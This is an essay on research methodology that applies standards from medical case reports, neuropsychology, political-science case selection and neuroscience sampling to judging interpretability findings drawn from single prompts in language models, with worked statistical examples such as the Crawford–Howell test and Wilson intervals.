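Doctors published striking single cases long before interpretability researchers did, and medicine has developed rules for writing up and judging them. A case report describes one patient's illness, treatment and outcome. Two large medical databases indexed 72,388 case reports in 2010, 45% more than in 2000, according to *CARE guidelines for case reports* (Riley, Barber and colleagues, 2017). Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes behaviour, have also worked out when one patient can support a general theory and how to test one patient's score statistically.

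### What one patient can show

Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, lists five uses for case reports, none of which requires a typical patient: recognising new diseases, detecting side effects of drugs, studying how diseases work, teaching, and recognising rare forms of known diseases. Vandenbroucke argues that case reports are very good at detecting something new but less reliable as a basis for decisions. A single report cannot show how often a drug causes a reaction, and it usually cannot rule out that the patient would have fallen ill anyway.

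Some reports turn out to be right. In 1963 *The Lancet* published one that linked a heart attack to Conovid, an oral contraceptive. Other researchers verified the link seven years later, but controlled studies persuaded doctors in general only after 13 years (Venning, 1982, *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*).

Later evidence has failed to support other case reports. In 1888, Paul Ehrlich first reported aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, in a young pregnant woman. Pregnancy has been on the list of possible causes ever since. Vandenbroucke describes a later search of the literature that found only one series of consecutive young women with the disease, and pregnancy was not worryingly common among them. Doctors had published further cases in pregnant women, but few considering how many women had been pregnant since 1888.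 In several of those cases, the disease did not improve when the pregnancy ended, or did not return with the next one. This evidence leaves little reason to think that pregnancy causes aplastic anaemia, though it doesn't rule it out.

Many young women are pregnant, so some of those who develop a rare disease will be pregnant by coincidence, and a doctor may wrongly infer a link. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with a feature that is active on most text, because it will probably be active on whichever prompt they study. Vandenbroucke points out that anyone writing a case report compares the patient with an imagined control group, and advises them to state what they expected, even in very crude numbers. Interpretability researchers can use a real control group by counting how often the feature is active on other prompts.

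A few single cases are enough to show that a drug caused harm. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, give the example of a kidney stone that consists entirely of a drug the patient was taking. If the drug makes up only a small part of the stone, the stone may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug later. The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" is closer to the first stone, and a feature that is merely active while the model answers is closer to the second. Aronson and Hauben add that even after a definitive case, researchers need independent data to quantify the risk. In the terms used for prompts, the case establishes an existence claim but not a prevalence claim.

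### How many reports anyone followed up

Venning collected 52 first reports of suspected drug reactions from four leading medical journals of 1963 and checked them 18 years later. Five were planned studies and 47 were anecdotal. Venning judged 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports (74%) clearly correct, a record that Vandenbroucke calls "amazingly good".

That figure depends heavily on reports that were already convincing in 1963. Of the 47 reports, 28 contained strong evidence themselves, such as a patient collapsing immediately after receiving the drug or a reaction returning when doctors gave the drug again (rechallenge). Later work verified only seven (37%) of the 19 reports without such evidence. The other 12 were not necessarily wrong. Eight concerned rare syndromes that nobody had since described in print with the same drug, and four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss in women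 taking the pill, where more anecdotes could not settle the question.

In 2003, Loke, Price and colleagues searched for follow-up studies of suspected drug reactions that five journals had reported in 1997, excluding reactions that were already known (*Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, 2006). Of 63 suspected reactions, 52 (83%) had not been evaluated further in detail, and controlled studies supported three. The remaining 60 could include many real reactions, because most of them had not been evaluated in detail. Meanwhile, one standard drug reference had added 15 of the suspected reactions and another had added seven, though only one of the additions in each had been confirmed.

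Interpretability has at least one similar case, the car-and-dog circuit, which was influential for years without a second example. A survey like that of Loke and colleagues would be useful here too. It could count how many of the mechanisms reported from a single prompt in a given year have since been tested on other prompts.

A doctor who sees one strange reaction may wait years for the next, which is a good excuse for not following up. Researchers with an open model can write fifty variants of a prompt and rerun an intervention on all of them, so rarity is a weak excuse for publishing just one. Some cases are still hard to repeat, because an incident in a deployed model may depend on a private conversation, and outsiders cannot rerun a model whose weights a company has not released.

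### The CARE checklist

In 2013 a group of clinicians, researchers and journal editors published CARE, a 13-item checklist of what a case report should contain. Most of the items have a counterpart in a report on a mechanism that researchers found on one prompt.

| CARE item | What the doctor reports | Counterpart for a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | The words "case report" and the main diagnosis or treatment | The words "case study", the behaviour and the model |
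| 5. Patient information | Symptoms, history, past treatments and their outcomes | The exact prompt, the model version, and earlier wordings with their results |
| 6. Clinical findings | Results of the physical examination | The model's answer and its probability before any intervention |
| 7. Timeline | Dates of the main events | The order in which the researcher chose the prompt, labelled features and intervened |
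| 8. Diagnostic assessment | Tests, reasoning and other diagnoses considered | Analysis settings and other explanations considered |
| 9. Treatment | Type, dose and duration, with reasons for any change | Type, layer and strength of the intervention, with reasons for any change |
| 10. Follow-up and outcomes | Positive and negative results, including unexpected events | Every intervention result, including failures and side effects |
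| 11. Discussion | Limitations, related literature and reasoning about cause | The same |

The patient's own perspective and informed consent have no obvious counterpart, while keywords, the abstract and the introduction carry over without much change.

The timeline is useful even for prompts, because it shows whether a researcher named a feature before or after seeing what the intervention did. The treatment item would cover trying several layers and keeping the one with the largest effect. The follow-up item would require researchers to report results that contradict their explanation, such as the result of one of the addition experiments on Haiku.

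However, none of CARE's 13 items covers how the authors chose the patient. An author could therefore complete the checklist for the one patient in forty who recovered, and never mention the other 39. Riley and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the choice of patients "is subject to selection bias" and that published cases may be outliers.

A checklist also does not guarantee that authors report the items on it. *Osteomyelitis of the jaws in patients with pycnodysostosis*, a review of bone infections in people with a rare genetic disease, scored 20 articles against CARE. Only one reported the reasoning behind the diagnosis and the other diagnoses considered. When the case is a prompt, this item is probably the most important after selection, because several explanations often fit the same behaviour. In *The CARE reporting guideline for writing clinical case report articles*,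 the EQUATOR Network advises using CARE to check how completely a case is reported, but not to appraise its quality.

### The investigator's whole experience

Many reviewers appraise case reports with a tool that Murad and colleagues published in 2018. It has featured in over a thousand systematic reviews, according to *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late*. Reviewers answer eight questions about each report, and *Dengue and Acute Pancreatitis* reproduces the questions in full. The first question, on selection, is whether the patients represent "the whole experience of the investigator" or whether the authors may have left out similar patients.

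If a clinic treated 40 people, a report on all 40 would represent its cases fairly, but a report on only the three who recovered would not. To judge whether the prompts in a case study are representative, a reader needs to know how many prompts, features or graphs were examined in total, including those that failed. The Haiku case studies give a rough success rate but not this total.

Even a complete count is less informative for prompts than for patients. A clinic has limited control over who walks in, so its full caseload is at least a sample of the people who fall ill nearby. A researcher writes the prompts, often hoping they will work. If a researcher tries 30 questions about state capitals and reports all 30, the report is complete, but the questions may bear little resemblance to what users ask. Readers therefore also need to know where the prompts came from. Political scientists have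 studied this selection problem in detail.

The remaining questions cover whether the authors established the patient's exposure and outcome properly, ruled out other causes, followed the patient for long enough and gave enough detail for others to replicate the work. Two apply mainly to drugs, and one of these is whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). A returning reaction is strong evidence in a patient, whose condition might have changed for many reasons. Switching a model's component off and on again on a single prompt adds no evidence, because the model repeats the same calculation and the original output returns automatically. The equivalent test is to switch off the component on a different prompt.

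The other question is whether a larger dose had a larger effect, which carries over well to interpretability. Researchers can apply a steering vector at ten strengths and publish the whole curve. For the experiment that made Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, the curve would show the strength at which the answer changed.

When reviewers add up the answers to a set of quality questions, the total can hide a poor answer on how patients were selected. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor–Associated Hemophagocytic Lymphohistiocytosis*, a review of a severe immune reaction to certain cancer drugs, used five questions and rated a report "Low Concern" if it satisfied at least four. A report could get that rating even if it was unclear how its patients were selected. That may be acceptable when the claim is only that the reaction exists. But detail about the patient can't make up for unknown selection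 when the claim is about how often the reaction happens, so reviewers should report the answer on selection separately.

### Repeated trials in one patient

A doctor can run an experiment on a single patient with an N-of-1 trial, in which the patient alternates between a treatment and a comparison, often a placebo, in random order. Ideally, neither the patient nor the doctor knows which one the patient is receiving. Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues (2012), in *CONSORT extension for N-of-1 trials (CENT) guidelines*, note that this design keeps the blinding, randomisation and controls that safeguard a large trial.

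Suppose a patient with chronic pain takes a drug one week and a placebo the other, in each of five pairs of weeks, with a coin toss deciding the order in each pair. If the drug did nothing, the chance that the patient would feel better in the drug week of all five pairs is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. That result would be fairly strong evidence that the drug helps this patient, but little evidence about its effect on anyone else.

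CENT is the reporting guideline for such trials. As *N-of-1 trials* explains, it covers the planned number and length of the periods, how the researchers generated the random order, and any washout period that lets one treatment wear off before the next. Authors should also report how they handled effects that carried over between periods, and explain any departure from their plan. SCRIBE is the counterpart for behavioural research, such as testing a speech therapy. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (2016) sets a minimum standard for reporting, while other guides cover experimental design.

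Researchers who study models can skip much of this. If a model's weights stay fixed, nothing carries over between runs, so no washout period is needed and the order doesn't matter. Researchers can also run exactly the same prompt with and without an intervention, a cleaner comparison than any doctor can make. But rerunning an identical calculation five times gives no more evidence than running it once. Repetition helps if the model samples its words at random, as when Jacopin generated 720 continuations, but it still measures variation only within the prompts used. To get the 3% in the example above, a researcher would need five independently chosen prompts.

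Placebos and blinding carry over to steering experiments. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as a placebo, because it shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. Blinding matters whenever a person judges the output. For example, someone who rates whether replies have become more polite should not know which ones came from the steered model. The CENT item on departures from the plan also applies directly, since researchers often change the layer or steering strength after the first attempt.

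Doctors can also combine N-of-1 trials into a series. CENT covers both series and individual trials, according to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*. A series shows both whether the drug works on average and how much its effect differs between patients. An interpretability researcher can do the same by repeating one intervention on many prompts and publishing the effect on each.

### Why neuropsychologists study single patients

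Neuropsychologists study patients with brain damage to learn how the healthy mind is organised, so their reasoning resembles that of researchers who ablate parts of a model. In 1986 Alfonso Caramazza argued that neuropsychologists should study patients one at a time, even when they have enough to form a group.

If one patient names 90% of objects correctly but only 30% of actions, and another does the reverse, their average is 60% on both, which suggests a general difficulty with naming that neither patient has. An average is informative only if all the patients have damage to the same mental process. Researchers can establish that only by examining each patient in detail, and Caramazza argued that the average adds nothing once they have done so.

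The same objection applies to circuits that researchers average over prompts, such as a single name circuit that hides the difference between the two name orders. Caramazza's remedy is less suitable for prompts, because researchers can analyse hundreds of them individually and group the similar ones. They don't have to choose between one case and a misleading average.

To generalise from one patient, Caramazza had to assume that healthy people's minds share the same basic organisation. Within one model, the weights are identical on every prompt, which is a stronger condition than sharing a basic organisation. One prompt can therefore show that a model contains a component capable of some operation, but not how often the model uses it. The assumption of shared organisation fails between models. In the rhyme studies, Gemma and Llama models differed at the line break.

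Caramazza also assumed that damage removes a process without creating new ones. This assumption can fail in language models, as it does in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over after an ablation. But interpretability researchers can always test the undamaged model, whereas neuropsychologists can rarely test a patient before the injury and so may mistake a lifelong peculiarity for an effect of the injury.

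### Double dissociations

A patient who fails one task and passes another may simply have found the first task harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern. Henry Molaison (H.M.) could hardly form lasting new memories after brain surgery but could repeat a short string of digits normally. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned new material normally. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, so short-term and long-term memory probably depend on partly separate processes.

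Researchers can look for a double dissociation in a model by finding one set of components whose ablation harms addition but spares name-choosing, and another whose ablation does the opposite. But this pattern is easy to find by searching. If researchers try hundreds of ablations, some will happen to harm addition more and others will happen to harm name-choosing more.

In 1995, David Plaut damaged a small neural network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. The damage could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although the network had no separate module for either. Plaut also compared many lesions of equivalent size, and their effects varied enough to raise doubts about conclusions from single cases. Unlike neuropsychologists, interpretability researchers can repeat equally severe damage many times, so they should show where the effect of their chosen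 ablation falls among the effects of many random ablations of the same size.

### Testing one patient against a small control group

Neuropsychologists often compare a patient with only five or ten healthy people of similar age and education. A group that small gives only rough estimates of the average and standard deviation. The obvious method is to count how many standard deviations the patient falls below the average and look up the result in a normal distribution table, but this treats both estimates as exact.

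John Crawford and David Howell proposed a correction in 1998:

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)).

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The test compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a small sample.

Suppose eight controls average 20 on a naming test, with a standard deviation of 4, and the patient scores 12. If we treat the controls' mean and standard deviation as those of the whole healthy population, the patient is two standard deviations below average, and only 2.3% of healthy people would be expected to score lower. Correcting for the small sample gives a t of −8/(4 × √(9/8)), or −1.89, and raises the estimate to 5.1%, so the patient no longer falls below the usual 5% threshold. With only five controls, the uncorrected method would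 label about 10% of healthy people as impaired when it should label 5%.

An interpretability researcher could use the same formula to compare the effect of ablating one feature with the effects of ablating eight random features on the same prompt, but there is seldom a reason to stop at eight. With 999 random features, the small-sample correction almost disappears, and the researcher can rank the effects instead. If the features are interchangeable apart from their labels, the chosen one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Unlike Crawford and Howell's formula, this calculation doesn't require the effects to follow a normal distribution.

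Both methods assume that the researcher picked the patient or feature without looking at the score under test. A researcher who searched for a striking feature should therefore compare it with the random features on held-out prompts.

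## How political scientists choose cases and neuroscientists sample cells

Political scientists choose which countries to study, much as interpretability researchers choose prompts. They often pick countries where something remarkable happened, such as a revolution or an economic boom, and they have argued for decades about how much this distorts their conclusions. Neuroscientists have a related problem, because much of what they know about the visual cortex comes from the cells that were easiest to record.

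### Labour repression and economic growth

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested the popular claim that some developing countries had grown so fast because they repressed labour. Many scholars had drawn this conclusion from the countries researchers usually studied: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments controlled workers tightly during their years of fastest growth, but the scholars had not checked carefully whether slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much.

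Geddes scored countries on labor repression, from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (banned or fully controlled unions, no real right to strike, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Her broadest sample was Taiwan and every developing country with World Bank data, except communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars.

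| Countries compared | Relation between repression and growth | R² |
|---|---|---|
| The five most-studied fast growers | None, though all five were fairly repressive | – |
| Seven East Asian countries | More repression, faster growth | 0.56 |
| Developing countries in general | Very slightly negative | 0.07 |
| Those at least as advanced as South Korea | No linear relation | 0.01 |

Repression accounts for 56% of the variation in growth (R²) in East Asia and 7% in the broadest sample, where the direction of the relationship also reverses. Choosing East Asian countries indirectly selected fast growers, even though region looks like a neutral criterion. Average growth there was 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

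Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since other factors could hide a real link. The repression scores are also rough, because most countries got a single score for 22 years of growth. If repression had changed sharply, the score was based on the more recent regime.

### How selecting on the outcome misleads

Suppose that 10 of 100 countries grow fast and that 8 of those 10 repress labour. Anyone who studies only the fast growers will find repression in 80% of them and may conclude that it causes growth. But if 72 of the 90 slow growers also repress labour, the share is 80% there too, and a country has a 10% chance of growing fast whether or not it represses labour.

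The same mistake is easy to make with prompts. A feature that is active on 80% of the prompts a model answers correctly may also be active on 80% of the rest. Researchers who discard the wrong answers before they start can't check whether this is so.

Selecting on the outcome can also make a real effect look smaller. In this invented example, each extra point on the cause raises the average outcome by 2.

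| Score on the cause | All outcomes | Average | Only outcomes of 4 or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |

If a researcher keeps only cases with outcomes of 4 or more, each extra point on the cause appears to raise the outcome by just 1, half the true effect of 2. This happens because cases that score low on the cause enter the sample only if something else raised their outcome. Selecting on the cause doesn't create this bias here. If the researcher keeps every case that scores 2 or 3 on the cause, the average outcome still rises from 4 to 6 between those scores.

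### The dispute over studying only successes

In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that if every case studied has the same outcome, "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of that outcome without considering cases that turned out differently.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, thought this went too far. Cases with the same outcome can rule out a supposedly necessary cause. One revolution without a foreign military threat would show that revolutions don't require one. Such cases can also suggest explanations nobody had considered. Collier and Mahoney still recommend including some contrasting cases, because leaving them out gives up a lot of evidence.

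Collier and Mahoney also doubted that Geddes had demonstrated selection bias in the statistical sense. Keeping only high outcomes should usually weaken a relation, as in the example above, but Geddes found a stronger relation in East Asia than elsewhere. They suspected that her choice of countries was partly responsible. Her comparison of 21 more advanced countries seemed to omit three of the seven East Asian ones, and Collier and Mahoney would have classified Chile, Argentina and Uruguay differently. With both changes, they expected a substantial positive correlation, though they called their conclusion tentative. Their objection to the regional comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't make the original argument valid, because five fast-growing repressive countries still can't show that repression causes growth.

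Another disagreement was about which cases a theory covers. Theda Skocpol had based her theory of social revolutions on France, Russia and China, and Geddes found that it fitted nine Latin American countries poorly. Collier and Mahoney replied that Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and that none of the nine qualified. Retests of circuits can lead to the same disagreement. A failure on reworded prompts counts against the original claim only if those prompts belong to the population of prompts that the claim covers, so researchers need to define that population before anyone runs the retest.

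Defenders of case studies also argue that tracing a process within one case is a different kind of inference from comparing many cases. Collier, Brady and Seawright, in *Sources of Leverage in Causal Inference*, distinguish data-set observations from causal-process observations. A data-set observation is one case's scores on all the variables, like a row in a spreadsheet. A causal-process observation is evidence of how something came about. For example, cabinet minutes might record that ministers dropped a reform because they feared a strike. The minutes are evidence about that decision even if a historian chose the case because the reform failed.

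An intervention on a single prompt gives evidence of this second kind. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, they compared the model's answers to the same prompt with and without the swap, so they needed no other prompts to show that the swap changed that answer.

Collier and Mahoney argue that studying a case more closely cannot cure selection bias. Cases with extreme outcomes often have unusual causes. A careful researcher will find those causes but may wrongly assume that they matter just as much in ordinary cases. Interpretability researchers who investigate only a model's strangest failures could make the same mistake about its everyday behaviour.

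### Seven types of case

Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, describe seven ways to choose a case deliberately, each of which has a counterpart in choosing prompts. Suppose researchers have measured how active a circuit is (the cause) and how strongly the model prefers the right answer (the outcome) across many prompts.

| Type | How researchers choose the case | Matching prompt |
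|---|---|---|
| Typical | It fits the general relation closely | The preference is about as strong as the circuit's activity predicts |
| Diverse | Several cases span the range of values | One prompt each with low, medium and high circuit activity |
| Extreme | Its cause or outcome is far from the average | The prompt on which the circuit is most active |
| Deviant | It fits the general relation badly | The circuit is highly active but the model answers wrongly |
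| Influential | It has an unusually large effect on the estimated relation | Removing this one prompt changes the estimate most |
| Most similar | Two cases match on everything measured except the cause of interest | Two prompts that differ in one word, which activates the circuit in only one of them |
| Most different | Two cases differ on nearly everything except the cause and the outcome | Prompts in English and Spanish that activate the same circuit and get the same answer |

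Seawright and Gerring illustrate the types with data on national wealth and democracy in 1995. Qatar and Saudi Arabia were extreme cases because they had the lowest possible democracy score. Singapore was deviant because it was much less democratic than its income predicted. Nepal had the most influence on the estimated relation.

None of these labels means much until researchers have measured many other cases. A prompt isn't typical in this sense just because it sounds ordinary.

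The passages that activate a neuron most strongly are extreme cases. Seawright and Gerring approve of using extreme cases to explore possible causes, as long as researchers compare them with the full range of cases. Deviant cases are especially useful for finding what an explanation has left out.

### Cases drawn at random

Fearon and Laitin (2013), in *Integrating Qualitative and Quantitative Methods*, write that researchers who add case studies to statistical work mostly choose cases that support their interpretation. Some researchers present a "hard case", where existing theories make the researcher's explanation look unlikely. Fearon and Laitin knew of no published work in which a researcher announced a hard case and then found that it didn't support the researcher's theory.

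They proposed choosing cases at random instead, and did so in their own research on civil war. They drew 25 countries from groups defined by region and by whether the country had had a civil war between 1945 and 1999. They then wrote a narrative for each country to check whether the causes in their statistical model had operated there.

The model had appeared to predict Algeria's civil wars well. It estimated that the country's risk of a civil war starting averaged 4.0% a year, compared with 1.7% for the average country, and that the risk was especially high around 1962 and 1992, when civil wars did begin. Researchers would have had little reason to look further at Algeria if it had not been drawn at random.

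The narrative showed that part of the explanation was wrong. Fearon and Laitin had interpreted low income as a sign of a weak state that couldn't suppress rebels, but Algeria had a strong army. Poverty seemed to matter instead because France had recently closed its borders to Algerian migrants, and an Islamist movement was recruiting young men who might otherwise have left. A circuit with a high faithfulness score can mislead in the same way if it produces the right output through a different process from the one described.

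Seawright and Gerring object that very small random samples are often unrepresentative. They simulated a score that ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5, then drew 500 random samples of five cases and 500 of 1,000 cases. The sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128 for the five-case samples and 0.009 for the larger ones. About a third of five-case samples would therefore miss the true average by more than 0.128.

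Neither sample size produced a bias, since the averages across all 500 samples were 0.508 and 0.499. Five cases give an imprecise estimate, however. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 25 cases would reduce it to about 0.06.

A political scientist who has time to study only two countries has good reason to choose them deliberately. Interpretability researchers can often run an automated test on 1,000 prompts, so they have less reason to hand-pick cases. The time limit matters more for attribution graphs, which people have to interpret one at a time.

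### The cells that experimenters recorded

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Experimenters traditionally studied it by recording one cell at a time while showing an animal simple images such as bars, spots and gratings. They tended to study cells that responded, so whether a cell entered the sample depended on its response.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2004 how much of V1 this approach had explained. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk linked to their book chapter, lists three groups of cells that experimenters tend to miss:

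- 5–10% have electrical signals that are too small to pick up easily.
- 5–10% don't respond to the images shown.
- 50–60% fire too rarely.

If no cell belonged to more than one group, experimenters would miss 60–80% of cells and adequately sample 20–40%. Olshausen allows for some overlap and settles on 40%, which he calls generous. Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, combines this with the share of the variation in cells' responses that existing models explain, about 30–40%:

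0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

On this estimate, neuroscientists understood 12–16% of what V1 does, which leaves about 85%.

Rarely firing cells make the largest difference to the result. Olshausen assumes an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which many cells are nearly silent and a few are very active. If the average rate is μ and experimenters miss every cell below a threshold θ, the share they record is

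e^(−θ/μ),

and the recorded cells have an average rate of θ + μ. With a true average of 4 spikes per second and a threshold of 3, experimenters would record 47% of cells, whose average rate would be 7. They would overestimate the typical activity of the area by 75%, even if they measured every recorded cell perfectly.

The 85% is a rough estimate built from other rough estimates. It also treats the unrecorded cells as completely unexplained, though some may behave just like the recorded ones. Later evidence suggests the concern was justified. The science news site Technology Networks describes an Allen Institute survey of the mouse visual cortex in which only a very small fraction of cells were of the classic kind. But the classic experiments used cats and monkeys, so the survey doesn't directly test the estimate.

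Interpretability researchers can avoid most of this sampling problem because they can record every unit in an open model and draw from the complete list. But they still have to choose the inputs, and they can't try them all. Olshausen calculates that an image patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2^384 possible versions, which is more than 10^100. A unit that looks inactive may respond to an input that nobody has tried.

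### Selecting and testing on different data

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists in 2009 about circular analysis, also called double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select an effect and to test it. Suppose a brain scan covers 1,000 locations, none of which responds more to faces than to houses. Random noise will still make some appear to respond more to faces. If researchers pick the ten locations with the largest differences and average those same measurements, the result will be about 2.7 standard errors above zero. In a new scan of the same ten locations, the expected average is zero.

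The remedy is to select with one set of data and test with an independent set. Fearon and Laitin did something similar when they calculated each country's risk of civil war. They estimated the model without that country's data, so its own history couldn't improve its prediction. They also point out that randomly chosen countries can provide a fresh test of a theory, because the countries a researcher knows best may have inspired it.

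Circular analysis is just as easy with language models. A researcher might ablate every attention head on 100 prompts, choose the ten with the largest effects, and report their average effect on those same prompts. Some heads will have ranked in the top ten partly because they happened to matter for the particular names or places in the prompts. The researcher therefore needs to measure the effect on held-out prompts. Held-out prompts from the same template can show that the effect doesn't depend on particular names, but the effect could still depend on the template.

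Passing a test on fresh data is weak evidence for an explanation if the test is too easy. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) call for severe tests, meaning tests that a false explanation would probably fail. Suppose a true explanation passes a test 95% of the time. If false ones pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by only about 1.6, compared with 19 if false ones pass 5% of the time.

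Vilas and colleagues recommend that researchers make predictions that would fail for an untrained model, and that they check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same result. They also suggest testing interpretability methods on systems whose design is known, to see whether the methods can rule out a false explanation. This is a good way to estimate how often false explanations pass, although a method that works on a simple known system may fail on a large language model.

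Vilas and colleagues' main example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers may find that a group of neurons in the middle layers affects the answer and conclude that those neurons store the fact. A more severe test is to edit the neurons and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Vilas and colleagues cite work showing that finding where a model carries a fact does not guarantee that an edit there will change the fact effectively.

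## Drawing prompts at random

Held-out prompts from a single template can't show how often a mechanism operates on other prompts. To estimate that, researchers need to draw prompts at random from a population they have defined beforehand. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the prompt population, such as "questions in English that users sent to this chatbot in May".
2. List the prompts in it, or write a program that generates them.
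3. Fix the rules for which prompts are eligible.
4. Draw prompts with a random number generator, and publish its seed so that others can repeat the draw.
5. Analyse every prompt drawn, however unpromising it looks.
6. Report every outcome, with separate counts of successes, failures and results that nobody could interpret.

Replacing prompts that give unreadable graphs brings back the selection that the random draw was meant to remove, because the final sample then contains only prompts that suit the method.

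### Random prompts from where?

The phrase "random prompts" means little unless researchers name the population they sampled. The prompts could be Wikipedia sentences, messages to a chatbot or randomly filled templates, and a circuit might operate on 2% of the sentences but 90% of the filled templates. The choice of model matters too. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks on what basis a finding can be extended from the models studied to others, and notes that prompts add another dimension to the problem.

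Sampling from real conversations still requires deciding how to handle near-duplicates. WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, contains large families of near-identical requests sent by automated programs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, grouped prompts that began with the same 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. That makes sense for studying the variety of things people ask for, but it would distort an estimate about the chatbot's actual traffic, which includes the repeated requests.

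A simple random draw can also miss rare but important prompts. If 1% of messages concern drug overdoses, a sample of 400 will contain about four. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing from each separately.

Researchers can draw from each group in proportion to its size or set a minimum number of prompts per group. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, divided more than 200,000 prompts into 20 groups by language and type of risk, then drew 1% from each, for a total of 1,993 prompts. Each group appears roughly in proportion to its size, so small groups contribute few prompts. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, instead gives every group a minimum number of prompts. With 400 prompts and 20 groups, each group gets at least 20.

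Researchers who oversample a rare group have to correct for it when they estimate an overall share. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary and 5% are about medication, and a researcher draws 200 of each. The mechanism appears on 180 of the ordinary prompts (90%) and 40 of the medication prompts (20%). Simply pooling them gives 220 out of 400, or 55%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

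0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865,

or 86.5%. The separate figures are also worth reporting, because 86.5% would badly mislead anyone who wanted to monitor conversations about medication. Choosing useful strata takes some knowledge of the mechanism. In the name-choosing task, for example, the order of the names would be a better basis for strata than the wording.

### One hundred questions about capitals

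In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to retest the kind of question in the Dallas case study. They wrote 100 prompts. Fifty had the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with each US state as the intermediate step once. The other fifty replaced "state" with "country" and had a country as the intermediate step.

They used GPT-5 mini to read the graphs. For each prompt, it described the features in the attribution graph, using the texts that activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, and then sorted the descriptions into named groups. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one of these groups corresponded to the right state or country. The researchers examined the other three graphs by hand and found that two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one had none.

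Patel and colleagues also changed the strength of these groups inside the model. Suppressing them made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, including on prompts the model had originally got wrong. Many studies discard such prompts, so keeping them makes this a better test of how widely the mechanism operates.

The count supports the claim that Gemma-2-2B nearly always has features for the intermediate place on questions built from this template. It doesn't cover other wordings, the questions people send to chatbots, or how often Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate step. The instructions to GPT-5 mini give "say California" as an example of a good group name and mention neighbouring states, so the researchers seem to have written them partly with this task in mind. The annotation may work less well on other subjects.

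### How precise is 97%?

Someone who draws another 100 prompts will probably get a slightly different count. The simplest 95% confidence interval for a share p observed in n prompts is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 97 out of 100, this gives 93.7% to 100.3%, which includes impossible values. For 100 out of 100, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true share is certain to be 100%.

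Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated data in which they knew the true share. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval, and reports that it performs well with as few as three trials.

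| Successes | Prompts | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 100 | 97% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 25% | 14.2% to 40.2% |
| 100 | 400 | 25% | 21.0% to 29.5% |

The last two rows use the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported for their graphs. With ten times as many prompts, the interval is about a third as wide.

Patel and colleagues constructed their prompts instead of drawing them at random, so the interval of about 92% to 99% is best read as the one they could report if they had drawn similar questions at random. It accounts for chance variation between such questions but not for a change of template.

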